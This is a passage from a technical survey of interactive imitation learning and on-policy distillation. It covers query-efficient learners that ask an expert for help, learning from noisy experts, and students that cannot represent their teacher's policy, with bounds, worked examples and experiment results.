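The eluder dimension can also be much larger than the star number. For thresholds on a line, the star number is 2 but the eluder dimension is infinite. If states arrive at distances 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on from the threshold, the learner is unsure every time. A learner using binary search avoids this by choosing the order of its questions. For single decisions on independently drawn states, Sekhari and colleagues replace E with a disagreement coefficient, which is small for thresholds, but they leave the same improvement for imitation to future work.

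Foster and colleagues point out that RAVIOLI doesn't deliberately explore either, so nothing in the algorithm directs it to the revealing state in their example.

On cart-pole, RAVIOLI took more episodes than DAgger to learn but used far fewer labels. With the same number of noisy labels, it also outperformed a version of itself that asked at every step. In some runs it had up to five experts, each of which acted competently only in its own range of cart positions and at random elsewhere. The learner asked all of them and still learned the task, which none of them could do alone.

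The learner in these runs was a small neural network, and it estimated disagreement by training another network to differ from it while still fitting the past data. The theorem's exact rule, which these runs didn't use, is computationally practical only for simple classes such as linear models. The result depended on a tuning constant, and small values mostly led to poor performance.

### When the margin is small everywhere

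If the expert is nearly indifferent in every state, the learner has to ask almost all the time. With a margin of 0.01, the learner needs on the order of 10,000 answers to find out which of two actions the expert prefers in a single state.

In an intermediate case for single decisions, the share of states with a margin below τ is proportional to τ, and the number of questions grows as N^(2/3). Without a restriction on the margins, the bound allows a question at every decision. The reward bound still holds in that case because Sekhari and colleagues measure loss by agreement with the expert's noisy answers, and choosing the slightly less likely action hardly changes that agreement.

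In an episode, the same choice can lose up to H points. If every state on the preferred path has a margin below τ, then n = NH and the term H·n allows a loss of H² per episode, which is more than the total reward available. Lowering τ reduces n but increases the other term. The margin measures how consistent the expert is, which can differ greatly from how much the choice affects the reward. If a driver passes a tree on the left half the time and on the right half the time, the margin is zero, and a learner that follows this rule would never stop asking which side to take, even though both are fine.

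### An environment that never resets

RAVIOLI acts before it receives the expert's answer, but it can start another episode if a wrong guess ruins the current one. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) studies a learner that gets only one continuous run, such as a car that nobody will replace after a crash. The environment and the expert may depend on the entire history, and the expert's policy may be stochastic. The main assumption is that this policy is on a finite or countable list of candidates, each with a prior weight.

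The imitator updates these weights by Bayes' rule, but only with actions that the expert chose. At each step it works as follows:

1. It ranks the candidates by their current weight. A candidate counts as a top model if its weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of itself and all the candidates ranked above it.
2. For each action, it takes the lowest probability that any top model gives.
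3. It acts with these probabilities. They usually add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability it asks the expert, who then chooses the action.

Suppose three top models give "left" probabilities of 70%, 60% and 50%, and "right" probabilities of 30%, 40% and 50%. The imitator goes left 50% of the time, goes right 30% of the time, and asks the expert the other 20%. As long as the true policy is among the top models, the imitator is never more likely to take an action without asking than the expert is to take that action.

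The true policy stays among the top models forever with probability at least 1 − α/w, where w is its prior weight. Setting α to a hundredth of w therefore gives 99%. Cohen and colleagues also prove that the cubes of the query probabilities, summed over all time, are on average at most

s = |A|·(24/w + 12)/α³,

where |A| is the number of actions. The expected number of questions in the first t steps is then at most s^(1/3)·t^(2/3). The imitator may never stop asking, but it asks at a shrinking share of steps.

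The constants in the bound are very large. With four actions, w = 1/1,000 and α = w/100, s is about 10²⁰, and the bound allows a question at every step until t exceeds s. Making the failure probability ten times smaller increases s a thousandfold.

The guarantee about unlikely events follows from comparing the imitator's policy with the expert's at each step. If the imitator asks the expert with probability θ, its probability of taking any action, including when the expert chooses, is at most 1 + θ times the expert's. Multiplying these factors across steps limits how much more likely any sequence of events is under the imitator than under the expert. An event that is sufficiently unlikely when the expert acts is therefore also unlikely when the imitator does. This holds if the true policy stays among the top models and neither the environment nor the expert reacts to who chose an action.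 Unlike most guarantees for imitation, this one doesn't need a limit on how bad an outcome can be.

However, the imitator's bound shrinks only with the cube of a logarithm of the event's original probability. It falls below 1 only if that probability is less than e^(−Q), where Q is the bound on the expected number of questions. In the example above, Q is about 460 million after 1,000 steps. At that point, multiplying the factors, each of which is at most 2, gives a better bound. The most useful case is an event the expert would never cause. The imitator won't cause it either while the true policy is a top model, because the lowest probability that the top models give the necessary action is zero.

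Cohen and colleagues tested the imitator on a toy problem with about half a million candidate policies. A travel agent recommends restaurants to three clients, who quit if the recommendations clearly stop matching their tastes. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps, the imitator asked an average of about 487 questions per run, and no client quit. Only about 12,000 steps in each run required a recommendation, so it asked for help with about 4% of them. With equal prior weights, the theorem's bound would become informative only after around 10⁵⁰ steps. The true policy is among the candidates by design, an assumption that Cohen and colleagues consider unrealistic in many settings, so the test doesn't show how the imitator performs when the true policy is missing.

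Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, let the learner generalise between similar states instead of keeping a list of complete policies. They show why help is needed with the "Heaven or Hell" problem, where one action leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. The learner can't safely find out which is which by trying both, but it can by asking an expert one question. An earlier paper, *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024), showed that avoiding disaster by asking for help is no harder than ordinary online learning, and Plaut and colleagues extend this result to total reward.

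In one algorithm, the learner asks the expert when the current state is far from any it has seen before. The share of steps on which it asks and the average reward lost per step both go to zero, even with infinitely many states. But the average loss falls very slowly when states have many dimensions. With n dimensions, the total loss after t steps grows as t^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). For n = 9, reducing the average loss tenfold takes 10²⁰ times as many steps.

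### Distance as a measure of novelty

*Sample-Efficient Expert Query Control in Active Imitation Learning via Conformal Prediction* (Firouzkouhi, Mirzaeedodangeh and Lindemann, 2025) also uses distance, but for robots that can restart. Its method, CRSAIL, begins with a policy cloned from demonstrations. It measures a state's novelty by the distance to the fifth-nearest expert-labelled state. The learner sets a threshold by running the cloned policy and picking the novelty value that a chosen fraction of the visited states exceed. From then on, it runs whole episodes, asks the expert afterwards about every state above the threshold, and retrains. Because the threshold stays fixed, the learner asks less often as labelled states cover more of the state space.

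Conformal prediction, a statistical method for calibrating such thresholds, guarantees that future states exceed the threshold no more often than the chosen fraction if they are statistically interchangeable with the calibration states. The states here aren't interchangeable, because the policy changes during training and states within an episode depend on each other. Firouzkouhi and colleagues acknowledge this and call the guarantee an idealised reference.

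Even if the guarantee held, it would ensure only that the learner skips at least 7% or 5% of states, since the fraction is set to 93% or 95% in the main experiments. It also wouldn't limit the learner's suboptimality. The evidence for CRSAIL is therefore its performance in three simulated tasks: balancing a double pendulum, pushing a cylinder with a robot arm (Pusher) and hopping on one leg (Hopper). The table compares it with DAgger and with whichever of two earlier selective methods, EnsembleDAgger and ThriftyDAgger, used fewer labels. The ranges cover different amounts of initial demonstration data.

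| Task | Total labels, as a share of DAgger's | Labels until expert level, as a share of DAgger's | Total labels against the better selective method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double pendulum | 3% | 6–73% | 65% fewer |
| Pusher | 28% | 26–65% | 48% fewer |
| Hopper | 37% | 46–82% | 33% more |

The totals overstate CRSAIL's advantage over DAgger, because DAgger keeps labelling every state until training ends, even after the policy has reached expert level. The middle column is a fairer measure of how many labels the learner needs.

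None of these counts include the initial demonstrations, which contain between 1,000 and 20,000 labels. On Pusher with 10,000 initial labels, CRSAIL needed another 184 labels to reach expert level and DAgger needed another 700, a difference of about 5% of all the labels. With 1,000 initial labels, CRSAIL needed to ask the expert for 260, so the 9,000 extra demonstration labels reduced its requests by fewer than 100.

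The results on Hopper are weaker. Firouzkouhi and colleagues attribute this partly to the expert, which usually falls after a few hops. Its data include both successful and failing behaviour, so a state can resemble those in the data and still be one the learner should avoid.

### When the learner is confidently wrong

Asking only under uncertainty relies on the learner being unsure whenever it might be wrong. Sekhari et al. and Cohen et al. ensure this by assuming that the true policy or model is among the learner's candidates. Suppose instead that every candidate policy switches action at a single threshold, but the expert makes an exception in a narrow band of states far from its threshold. After enough labels near the threshold, the remaining candidates all agree on what to do in the band, and they are all wrong. The learner may then pass through the band in every episode without asking,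 and because it gets new data only by asking, nothing corrects the mistake. DAgger would get a label each time it visited the band.

The confidence-based learner that Judah and colleagues tested also stopped asking too early on some tasks.

A distance rule doesn't depend on the learner's confidence, so CRSAIL would query the expert in the band if few labelled states were nearby. But if the band is narrow and the states on both sides have plenty of labels, CRSAIL would not query there. For the same reason, it doesn't concentrate its queries around a sharp switch in the expert's behaviour, where mistakes are likely. Firouzkouhi and colleagues suggest that future work add action similarity to the distance.

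CRSAIL also responds to noise in the opposite way to RAVIOLI. It stops querying the expert about a state once five labelled states are close enough to it, however inconsistent the expert's answers are. With two actions and a margin of 0.2, the majority of five answers is wrong about a third of the time. RAVIOLI would keep querying the expert about such a state, but also about the tree.

A learner could guard against confident mistakes by also asking a few random questions. If the band takes up one step in 50 and the learner asks about one random state in every tenth episode, it needs about 500 episodes and 50 labels on average to get a label in the band. However, a learner whose candidates are all thresholds still couldn't represent the exception after finding it.

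## Learning from an expert that makes random errors

Cloning with the logarithmic loss needs few demonstrations, but the guarantee assumes that they come from the policy the learner wants to match. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (Sriraman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) drops this assumption. At each step, the expert follows a good policy π* with probability 1 − η and otherwise draws its action from a noise policy ν. (In this section η is the noise level, not a classifier's error rate.) The learner sees only this mixture but has to earn as much reward as π*. Such noise includes typos in human text and a language model's occasional poor word choices.

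Each sample is a whole episode, either a noisy expert trajectory or one of the learner's own episodes with one noisy label at every state. The policy class is finite and contains π*. The learner doesn't know the transition probabilities but, to begin with, knows η and ν.

### Errors that ruin the rest of a demonstration

A demonstration of H steps contains no errors with probability (1 − η)^H. For H = 50, that is 1 in 13 when η = 5% and 1 in 70,000 when η = 20%. The expert carries out its errors, so each one can take the episode to a state π* would never visit, and in the worst case nothing after that error is informative.

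Sriraman and colleagues prove a lower bound with a corridor of H states, where one action leads to the next state and every other action leads to a dead end. The two candidates for π* differ only in the last state, and before that state the expert's random errors always lead to a dead end. With H = 50 and an error rate of η = 20%, only one demonstration in 56,000 reaches the last state. A learner with 10,000 demonstrations therefore has an 84% chance of never seeing the expert act there. If the whole reward depends on the action in that state, a learner that guesses wrong gets none of it.

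The natural way to clone a noisy expert is to mix the known noise into every candidate and pick the one whose noisy version gives the recorded actions the highest probability. If π* is deterministic and an episode can pay at most R, this takes on the order of

R·log|Π| / (ε·(1 − η)^(H+2))

trajectories for a suboptimality of ε. The proof works backwards from the last step. Noise shrinks the visible difference between two candidates in any one state by a factor of order (1 − η)². Each earlier step adds a factor of 1 − η, the chance that the noise leaves the episode on course. The corridor gives an exponent of H + 1, so the upper bound is nearly exact.

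The bound is about 14 times larger at η = 5% than with an expert that makes no errors, and about 110,000 times larger at η = 20%. Noise is fairly harmless when the expert makes no more than about one error per episode. At η = 2%, the bound is about 3 times larger.

Errors in the corridor are irreversible, as they are on the cliff. In tasks where the expert can recover from errors, a demonstration that goes off course may contain corrections that clean demonstrations lack, as in the noisy demonstrations that Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues studied.

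### Labels on the learner's own path

An interactive learner can walk down the corridor itself and ask for a label in the last state. A wrong label doesn't push the learner into the dead end. In this example, noise in the last state picks each of the two candidate actions with equal probability, so at η = 20% an answer is right 90% of the time. The majority of five answers is right 99% of the time, so the learner needs five episodes instead of tens of thousands of demonstrations.

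For deterministic policies in general, Sriraman and colleagues compare the noisy labels with the labels that the learner's policy would predict, on states that this policy visits. For any horizon, the distance between the learner's episodes and those of π* is at most of order 1/(1 − η)² times the distance between these two sets of labels. The same inequality covers demonstrations in which the expert acts correctly but some of its actions are recorded incorrectly. Offline learning becomes exponentially hard only when the errors affect which states the episode visits.

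Their general algorithm, NAIL (Noise-robust Aggregation for Imitation Learning), works like STAGGER but queries the expert for a label at every state of an episode. It mixes the known noise into each candidate policy to get a noisy version of that policy. After each episode, it multiplies the candidate's weight by the geometric mean of the probabilities that the noisy version assigned to the H labels.

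The guarantee concerns the squared Hellinger distance between the learner's trajectories and those of π*, here scaled to lie between 0 and 1. To bring its expected value down to ε, NAIL needs on the order of

H²·log|Π| / (ε²(1 − η)²)

episodes. Every interactive learner needs at least order ηH/(ε²(1 − η)²) in the worst case, so roughly a factor of H remains open.

This bound is polynomial in H but still large. For a deterministic π*, suboptimality is at most of order R times the distance, so the running example (R = 50, target suboptimality 1) requires a distance of about 1/50, ignoring constants. At 20% noise, the formula then gives 1.4 billion episodes, more than the 760 million trajectories in the offline bound. NAIL's bound is smaller than the offline bound only for longer episodes. With H = R = 100, it is about 22 billion episodes, compared with 10¹⁴ trajectories offline.

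### Rare actions hidden by noise

The 1/ε² in NAIL's bound comes from stochastic policies. Suppose one candidate policy never brakes at a certain point on the road and another brakes there 1% of the time. With a clean expert, a single instance of braking rules out the first policy, and if the second is correct, it takes about 100 visits on average to see one. If noise replaces 20% of the expert's actions (η = 20%) and half of the replacements are braking, the learner has to distinguish a braking rate of 10% from one of 10.8%, which takes thousands of labels.

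A condition called κ-domination limits this effect. If π* or another candidate policy ever takes an action, the noise may give that action at most κ times the sum of the probabilities that the two policies give it. In the braking example, κ is 50. For two deterministic policies, κ is never more than 1, because any action that one of them takes has probability 1.

Under κ-domination, an elimination algorithm removes H from the bound altogether. It runs each candidate in turn, collects noisy labels, and discards the candidate if another one explains the labels much better. The number of episodes is of order

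(1 + ηκ)·|Π|·log|Π| / (ε(1 − η)²).

The factor |Π| makes this a purely theoretical result, since the running example has about 10⁶⁰ candidate policies and the algorithm has to try them all. Sriraman and colleagues leave open whether log|Π| would be enough. They show that some dependence on κ is unavoidable, even in single-step episodes.

### When the noise is unknown

A learner that doesn't know η and ν may be unable to identify π*, however many labels it gets. For example, an expert whose π* is "always go left" and who has 20% noise gives the same answers as an expert with 10% noise whose π* already strays from left in 11% of cases, so the learner can't tell how much of the straying to copy.

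Sriraman and colleagues therefore assume that π* is deterministic, that η is at most a known α, and that the noise never gives any action a probability above ρ. They also require α(1 + ρ) < 1. The expert then gives the correct action with probability at least 1 − α and each wrong action with probability at most αρ, so the correct action is always the most likely answer. The expert's margin, as Sekhari and colleagues define it, is at least 1 − α(1 + ρ).

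The algorithm for this case, NAILGUN, always takes the action whose supporting candidates have the most total weight. After each episode, it multiplies each candidate's weight by a fixed factor, √((1 − α)/(αρ)), for every label the candidate matches. With up to 20% noise spread evenly over four actions, the factor is 4.

The proof tracks the total weight of the candidates relative to the weight of π*. This ratio starts at |Π| and can't fall below 1. If the learner makes a mistake anywhere in an episode, candidates with at least half the total weight disagree with π* somewhere on its path. On average, each of them loses a constant share of its weight relative to π*, which reduces the ratio by a constant factor. The expected number of episodes with a mistake is therefore at most a constant times log|Π|, however long training goes on. In the running example with 20% noise, it is about 620.

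Choosing one of the learner's policies at random then gives a suboptimality of ε after order

R·log|Π| / (ε(1 − α(1 + ρ))²)

episodes, without H and without knowledge of the noise. The table evaluates the bounds for the running example, with noise spread evenly over the four actions and α set to the true noise level.

| Noise level | Demonstrations without noise | Offline bound | NAILGUN's bound |
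|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 36% | 20,000 trajectories | 7,300 episodes |
| 5% | 1 in 13 | 100,000 trajectories | 7,900 episodes |
| 10% | 1 in 190 | 1.7 million trajectories | 9,100 episodes |
| 20% | 1 in 70,000 | 760 million trajectories | 12,300 episodes |

Including the constants raises 12,300 to about 31,000. A trajectory and an interactive episode each contain 50 expert actions here, so the ratios stay the same when we count labels instead.

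These bounds assume that the expert's errors are independent across queries. If a driver misjudges the same bend in the same way on every lap, asking again won't correct the label.

### Experiments with language models

Sriraman and colleagues tested a practical version of NAIL on small language models, where each step is one token. This version trains a network by gradient descent instead of weighting policies. The learner writes a text by always choosing its most likely token, and the expert gives feedback at each position. In the forward variant, the expert labels each position with a token of its own. In the reverse variant, the learner samples a token and the expert returns the probability it assigns to that token. In their comparison, standard on-policy distillation differs only in that the learner samples its text at random.

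In one task, a one-layer transformer adds 31 digits modulo 7 and writes out each running total. With a clean expert, cloning learned fastest. The noisy expert replaces a total with a random digit 20% of the time, and after its first wrong total, everything it writes is random. Only 0.3% of its demonstrations are correct throughout, or about 9,000 of the 3 million the learner saw. By comparison, the clean expert needed about 160,000 examples in its own training to reach perfect accuracy. Cloning and both variants of standard distillation failed to learn from the noisy expert, while both variants of NAIL reached perfect accuracy.

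This noise was designed to recreate the corridor problem. It also affects feedback on the learner's text, because the expert's labels become random once the learner writes a wrong total, even when η is zero. This handicaps any method that samples its text at random, so standard distillation, which fails here, may not fail under milder noise. A little noise helped cloning learn faster in some runs where the sums were shorter or the noise was lower.

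The other task, GSM-8K, consists of school mathematics word problems. The expert was a Gemma 3 model with 1 billion parameters. The learner was a Gemma 3 model with 270 million parameters, which solved 9.09% of the test problems before training. The expert solved 59.89% when sampling at temperature 1. At temperature 4, which makes its choice of tokens far more random, it wrote largely meaningless text and solved none.

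Cloning and standard distillation scored 0% after training on the temperature-4 expert, but both variants of NAIL ended above the learner's original 9.09%. A higher temperature flattens the expert's probabilities without changing which token ranks highest, so its predictions on a sensible text still contain some useful information. With the temperature-1 expert, all the interactive methods clearly beat cloning, and the forward variants reached about 40%. The interactive methods may have done better than cloning because the learner is small and probably can't represent the expert's policy.

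### What the expert is asked

Liu, Wei and Zimmert (2026), in *Reverse-KL Policy Distillation*, identify a drawback of interaction that is unrelated to noise. Their learner tries to match the expert as it is. They measure its error by the reverse Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the logarithm of the ratio of a trajectory's probability under the learner to its probability under the expert, averaged over the learner's trajectories. This penalises the learner heavily for doing things the expert almost never does, but only lightly for leaving out some of what the expert does.

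If the expert reveals its full distribution over actions at every state, and the policy class Π contains the expert's policy, the learner needs on the order of B·log|Π|/ε trajectories to reach a divergence of ε. This rate is the same whether the expert or the learner generates the trajectories. B limits how much of the divergence can come from rare trajectories with very large disagreements, and it may grow with H.

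Offline and interactive learning differ if the expert reveals only the probability of the action it takes. Under a stricter condition, that no candidate produces any trajectory more than e^B times as often as the expert does, offline learning keeps the same rate, but an interactive learner can need about m/(1 + log m) times as many episodes, where m is the smallest of the number of actions, |Π| and e^B.

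For example, if an expert strongly favours one word out of 100,000, a single sample from the expert reveals the word. A learner that instead proposes words and is told how likely each one is will usually find out that its proposal was wrong. The factor is about 8,000 for m = 100,000, ignoring constants, and less than 2 for the four actions in the running example.

DAgger and NAIL avoid this problem because the expert supplies its own action as the label. Similarly, on the clean addition task, the forward variant of NAIL, which uses labels from the expert, learned much faster than the reverse variant, in which the expert only scores the learner's tokens.

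Liu and colleagues also show that common training objectives for on-policy distillation can get stuck on a bad policy. In their example, the policy class contains a nearly perfect policy and a bad one, but not the expert's own. The bad policy often visits a state that the good policy would handle poorly but almost never reaches. A learner that starts with the bad policy compares the two on the bad policy's trajectories, where the good policy scores worse, so it keeps the bad one. They fix this by giving less weight to states that the candidate policy would rarely reach and capping the loss from any one episode, which restores the optimal rate when the expert reveals its full distribution.

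### Several teachers and two different targets

Offline and on-policy distillation may also have different optimal policies. Di, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Off- vs On-Policy Distillation*, study a learner with several teachers. Offline distillation normally minimises the forward KL divergence, which averages over the teachers' texts, and its optimum is a weighted arithmetic mean of the teachers' probabilities for each complete response. For on-policy distillation with the reverse divergence, the optimum is a weighted geometric mean of those probabilities, rescaled to add up to 1. The two optima are the same with a single teacher, but Di and colleagues suggest treating the learner's starting model as a second teacher if training keeps the learner close to it.

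For each target, they give an algorithm whose total divergence from that target grows only logarithmically with the number of training rounds. The bounds also grow with |A|^H, where |A| is the number of possible tokens, because the algorithms learn every possible beginning of a text separately. The bounds establish what each method converges to but would be useless for estimating how much data a real model needs.

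Suppose a question has ten possible answers and we average the predictions of two teachers. One has 90% of the weight and gives the correct answer a probability of 99%, and the other guesses uniformly. The arithmetic mean gives the correct answer a probability of 90%, while the geometric mean gives it 98%. This difference could help explain why on-policy distillation tends to preserve what a model already knows. The geometric mean loses its advantage once the good teacher's probability for the correct answer falls below about 76%.

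A confidently wrong teacher can lower the geometric mean more than the arithmetic mean, because a probability close to zero pulls the whole product down. The arithmetic mean in this example can't fall below 89%. But the second teacher has to be extremely wrong before this matters. If it gives the correct answer a probability of one in a million, the geometric mean is still 94%, and it drops to 50% only when that probability is around 10⁻¹⁸.

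Long texts create a subtler problem for the geometric mean. In another example from Di and colleagues, the good teacher starts with the correct one of two tokens 99% of the time. After the correct token its continuation is nearly deterministic, but after the wrong one it chooses every token at random. The second teacher, with 10% of the weight, always chooses at random. The geometric mean favours beginnings with many plausible continuations, so the correct first token becomes less likely as the text gets longer. Its probability is 98% for a single token and 75% for H = 50, and beyond about 67 tokens the wrong first token is more likely. Under the arithmetic mean, the correct first token has a probability of 94% at any length.

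Di and colleagues pair each source of text with one divergence, but other combinations are possible. In the forward variant of NAIL, for example, the expert labels the learner's text. On the addition task with 20% noise, Sriraman and colleagues also tried several mixtures of the forward and reverse objectives, always on text made of the learner's most likely tokens. All of the mixtures reached perfect accuracy, while standard distillation failed with either objective. In that experiment, which text the expert gave feedback on mattered more than which divergence was used.

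## Learners that cannot represent the expert's policy

Most of the guarantees so far assume realizability, meaning that the learner can represent the expert's policy. A student model with about a quarter of its teacher's parameters probably violates that assumption, and any small network trained to imitate a person may too.

Suppose that even the best policy in the class disagrees with a deterministic expert on a fraction ν of the expert's states. For behaviour cloning that minimises disagreements, the classical bound on suboptimality is then of order RH·(log|Π|/N + ν), which Foster and colleagues note is tight in general. More demonstrations don't reduce the ν term, which adds 25 points in the running example when ν = 1%. The factor of H disappears if some policy in the class is close to the expert in χ²-divergence, a strict measure of distance between whole trajectories. But this divergence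 is infinite for any policy that gives zero probability to something the expert does.

Interaction can help a learner that cannot represent the expert's policy, even when episodes are very short, because the learner may not need to learn the difficult part of the expert's behaviour.

### A complicated choice that doesn't matter

Foster and colleagues illustrate this with an episode of two steps:

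1. The learner picks one of N actions. Half of them form a secret set S, and the expert picks at random from S.
2. Actions in S lead to an easy state, where everything earns 1 point. The others lead to a hard state, where only one of two actions earns the point. The expert knows which one but never goes there.

The expert's first action is hard to imitate because there are roughly 2^N possible sets. Getting it wrong is harmless, since the expert could still earn the point from the hard state, so an interactive learner can choose its first action at random. It reaches the hard state half the time, and a single label there gives it a policy that always earns the point. Seven episodes are enough with 99% probability for any N.

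Demonstrations never contain the hard state, so an offline learner must learn S to avoid it. Foster and colleagues prove that this takes order N trajectories, but only for "proper" learners, which must return a policy from the class, here one that picks at random from some set of N/2 actions. An "improper" learner, which doesn't have this restriction, could watch one demonstration and repeat its first action forever, which would always earn the point. The comparison is also slightly uneven, because the successful interactive policy picks among all N actions and so lies outside the class. Foster and colleagues expect that improper offline learners would also fail on a more complicated example.

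### An expert that reports values

In a variant of the example, the hard state also has N actions. Half of them earn the point, and the expert picks at random among those. Both steps are now hard to imitate, and a proper learner needs on the order of N episodes even if it can ask for labels.

Suppose, however, that the expert reports how much reward each action would lose if the expert took over afterwards. One visit to the hard state then reveals all the good actions, and the learner can pick any of them. Ross and Bagnell's algorithm AggreVaTe uses this feedback. Earlier theory had shown only that AggreVaTe does no worse than DAgger, but here its advantage over DAgger grows without limit as N increases. Adding the same values to demonstrations doesn't help, because demonstrations cover only states the expert visits.

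Few experts can supply such numbers. A driver can say "brake here" but would struggle to put a value on every other option.

### Matching the expert's reward instead of its actions

*When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?*, by Viano, Moulin and colleagues, gives an algorithm that needs only the expert's actions but can take advantage of a simple expert value function. As in the definition of recoverability, Q*_h(s, a) is the expected reward for taking action a in state s at step h and then letting the expert choose all later actions. The learner has a class 𝒬 of candidate value functions that contains Q*, but its class of policies need not contain the expert's policy.

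The starting point is an identity known as the performance difference lemma:

J(π*) − J(π) = Σ_h E[ Q*_h(s, π*) − Q*_h(s, π) ].

Here s is the state that the learner's policy π reaches at step h, and Q*_h(s, π) is the average of Q*_h over the actions that π might choose in s. To see why it holds, suppose the learner acts for the first h steps and the expert for the rest. Increasing h by one changes the expected reward by one term of the sum, and going from h = 0 to h = H replaces the expert with the learner entirely.

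The learner can sample the states by running π and query the expert for actions, but it doesn't know Q*. It can still bound each term by the largest value that any candidate in 𝒬 would give. This creates a game between a policy and a value function. The value function is the candidate that assigns the expert's actions the highest value relative to the learner's, and the policy shifts towards the actions with high values under that candidate. If the expert's actions have no higher value than the learner's even under the worst candidate, the learner gets as much reward as the expert, whatever the true rewards are.

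A difficulty is that changing the policy also changes the states on which the learner measures the gap. The algorithm, OVI (On-Policy Value-Based Imitation), avoids this by training one time step after another, as forward training does, so the states at step h stay the same while the policy for that step changes. For each step h, OVI does the following:

1. It runs the policies for steps 1 to h − 1 many times and asks the expert for one action in each state it reaches at step h.
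2. It starts with a policy that chooses uniformly among the actions.
3. It finds the candidate Q with the largest average gap between the expert's actions and the current policy on the collected states.
4. It multiplies the probability of each action a in state s by e^(ηQ(s, a)), where η is a small step size, and rescales.
5. It repeats steps 3 and 4 K times and uses the average of the K policies at step h.

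To reach a suboptimality of ε, OVI needs on the order of

H⁵R⁴·log|A|·log(|𝒬|/δ)/ε⁴

labels, where R is the most reward an episode can pay (written Q_max in the paper). Each time step needs an accuracy of ε/H, which requires a K of order H²R²·log|A|/ε². The policies in the game depend on sums of up to K candidates, so there are about |𝒬|^K of them to estimate reliably, which puts another factor of K into the number of labels. If 𝒬 is convex, meaning that it contains every average of its members, a sum of candidates is just a multiple of a single one. The extra factor disappears and the bound improves to order H³R²/ε², times a measure of the size of 𝒬.

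In the running example, the general bound gives about 2 × 10¹⁵ labels even if 𝒬 contains only two functions. The variant OVI+ needs on the order of H³R²·log|𝒬|/ε² labels for any finite class, or about 200 million in this example, although its number of episodes still grows as 1/ε⁴. Cloning with the logarithmic loss needs on the order of HR·log|Π|/ε labels when the expert is deterministic and its policy is in the class. OVI+ therefore has the smaller bound only if log|Π| is at least 125,000 times log|𝒬|. If 𝒬 contains two functions, a policy class that allows a free choice between two actions in each of 125,000 states reaches this threshold.

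Another variant, Q-OVI, reduces the number of both labels and episodes to order 1/ε², but it has to go through the value functions one by one, which is impractical for neural networks.

### When values are simpler than policies

Viano and colleagues give an example with a gap of that size, in which a robot's camera also records irrelevant background, such as a television. Two actions are equally safe, a third is not, and the expert chooses between the safe ones by some complicated function of the image. Even with only 20 black-or-white pixels, it takes over a million bits to specify a policy from a class that contains every such expert. The value function does not depend on the image, so two parameters can describe it. However, the example shows only that the expert is hard to represent exactly, because always taking the first action would earn twice as much as the expert.

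If the expert is optimal, a learner can also turn any policy class into a value class that is no larger. For each policy, it gives the maximum value to every action the policy might take and zero to the rest. OVI still works with these values, even though they aren't the true ones.

This shortcut fails for a mediocre expert. Suppose one of two actions earns a point at every step and the expert takes it 90% of the time. Since the expert takes both actions, both get the same value, and a policy based on these values chooses each half the time. It earns 0.4 fewer points per step than the expert, or 20 fewer over a 50-step episode, no matter how many times the learner queries the expert.

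### Why interaction and values are both necessary

An offline learner can't exploit a simple value function in the same way. Viano and colleagues prove this with a two-step process similar to the one above, but with order X states. In many starting states, two actions are equally valuable if the expert takes over afterwards. The expert always takes one of them, and the other leads to a state that no demonstration contains. Two value functions cover all possible environments, yet every offline learner needs order X/ε trajectories in the worst case. Memorising one demonstrated action is no longer enough, because it gives no information about the other starting states. OVI needs only one label in the state that the demonstrations don't contain.

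The result is worse for learners that build their policies directly from value functions. In a three-state version, such a learner must treat the two first actions alike, so it enters the unfamiliar state with constant probability. It loses at least a quarter of a point on average, even with unlimited demonstrations.

Offline methods can escape these bounds under stronger assumptions. One such method, SPOIL, works if 𝒬 contains the value function of every policy the learner might produce, not only the expert's. 𝒬 need only contain the expert's value function if the expert is optimal and its demonstrations cover all the states the learner might reach, but Viano and colleagues don't consider such coverage easy to obtain.

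Representing the reward alone is not enough, even with interaction. In another two-step family, the learner knows the exact reward function but still needs order X/ε rounds of interaction, because it cannot tell from the reward which first action leads to the states worth reaching. The value function contains that information.

| What the learner can represent | Demonstrations only | With expert labels on its own path |
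|---|---|---|
| The reward | Not enough | Not enough |
| The expert's value function | Not enough | Enough (OVI) |
| The expert's policy | Enough (cloning) | Enough (DAgger) |

"Enough" means that the number of samples grows at most polynomially with H, 1/ε and the logarithm of the class size. The top row applies to environments with unknown dynamics. A language model's dynamics are known, since each step appends a token to the text, so the negative result for rewards doesn't cover it.

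### Shrinking the learner's network

Viano and colleagues tested this on four standard control tasks, including cart-pole. The expert was a network with two hidden layers of 64 units each, and the learners had two hidden layers of 2 to 64 units each. Offline methods received 10 expert trajectories, while interactive methods received 10 rounds of labels on their own trajectories. Each result is an average over 50 random seeds.

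At full width, cloning and DAgger did well on all four tasks. Both got worse as the network shrank, while OVI did best across the range of sizes and still performed well with 2 units per layer. SPOIL generally declined faster than OVI, most clearly on cart-pole and on Acrobot, where the learner must swing up a two-part pendulum. So neither labels nor value functions alone explain the result.

Network width is only a rough proxy for realizability, and nobody checked whether the smallest networks could represent the expert's values. The experiments also used a single policy for all time steps, whereas the theorem uses a separate policy for each step.

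In a synthetic environment that does satisfy the assumption, OVI's suboptimality fell much faster than DAgger's. DAgger's trajectories moved closer to the expert's, while OVI's stayed at a constant distance. OVI had learned to earn the same reward by behaving differently, which is an advantage if only reward matters but a drawback if the learner should also copy how the expert behaves.

Language models can show a similar pattern. Zhang and colleagues found no benefit from on-policy distillation when the student could represent the expert, but they also studied students that could not. For these students, offline imitation unavoidably depends on how well the expert's data cover the student's behaviour. On-policy distillation can avoid this dependence if the expert's preferences among tokens align with the reward. Its students can match the expert's accuracy even though their next-token probabilities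 remain very different from the expert's.

### When the class contains nothing suitable

A learner may be unable to represent the expert's values either. Li and Zhang (2024), in *Agnostic Interactive Imitation Learning*, study this "agnostic" case, in which the policy class can be anything. They build on a bound by Ross and colleagues. Over N rounds of training, the suboptimality of a policy drawn at random from those rounds is at most

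μH·(ν′ + Reg/N).

Here ν′ is the error rate of the best single policy in the class, measured on all the states the learner visited during training. Reg, the regret, is the expected number of extra mistakes the learner makes compared with that policy, counting one sampled state per round.

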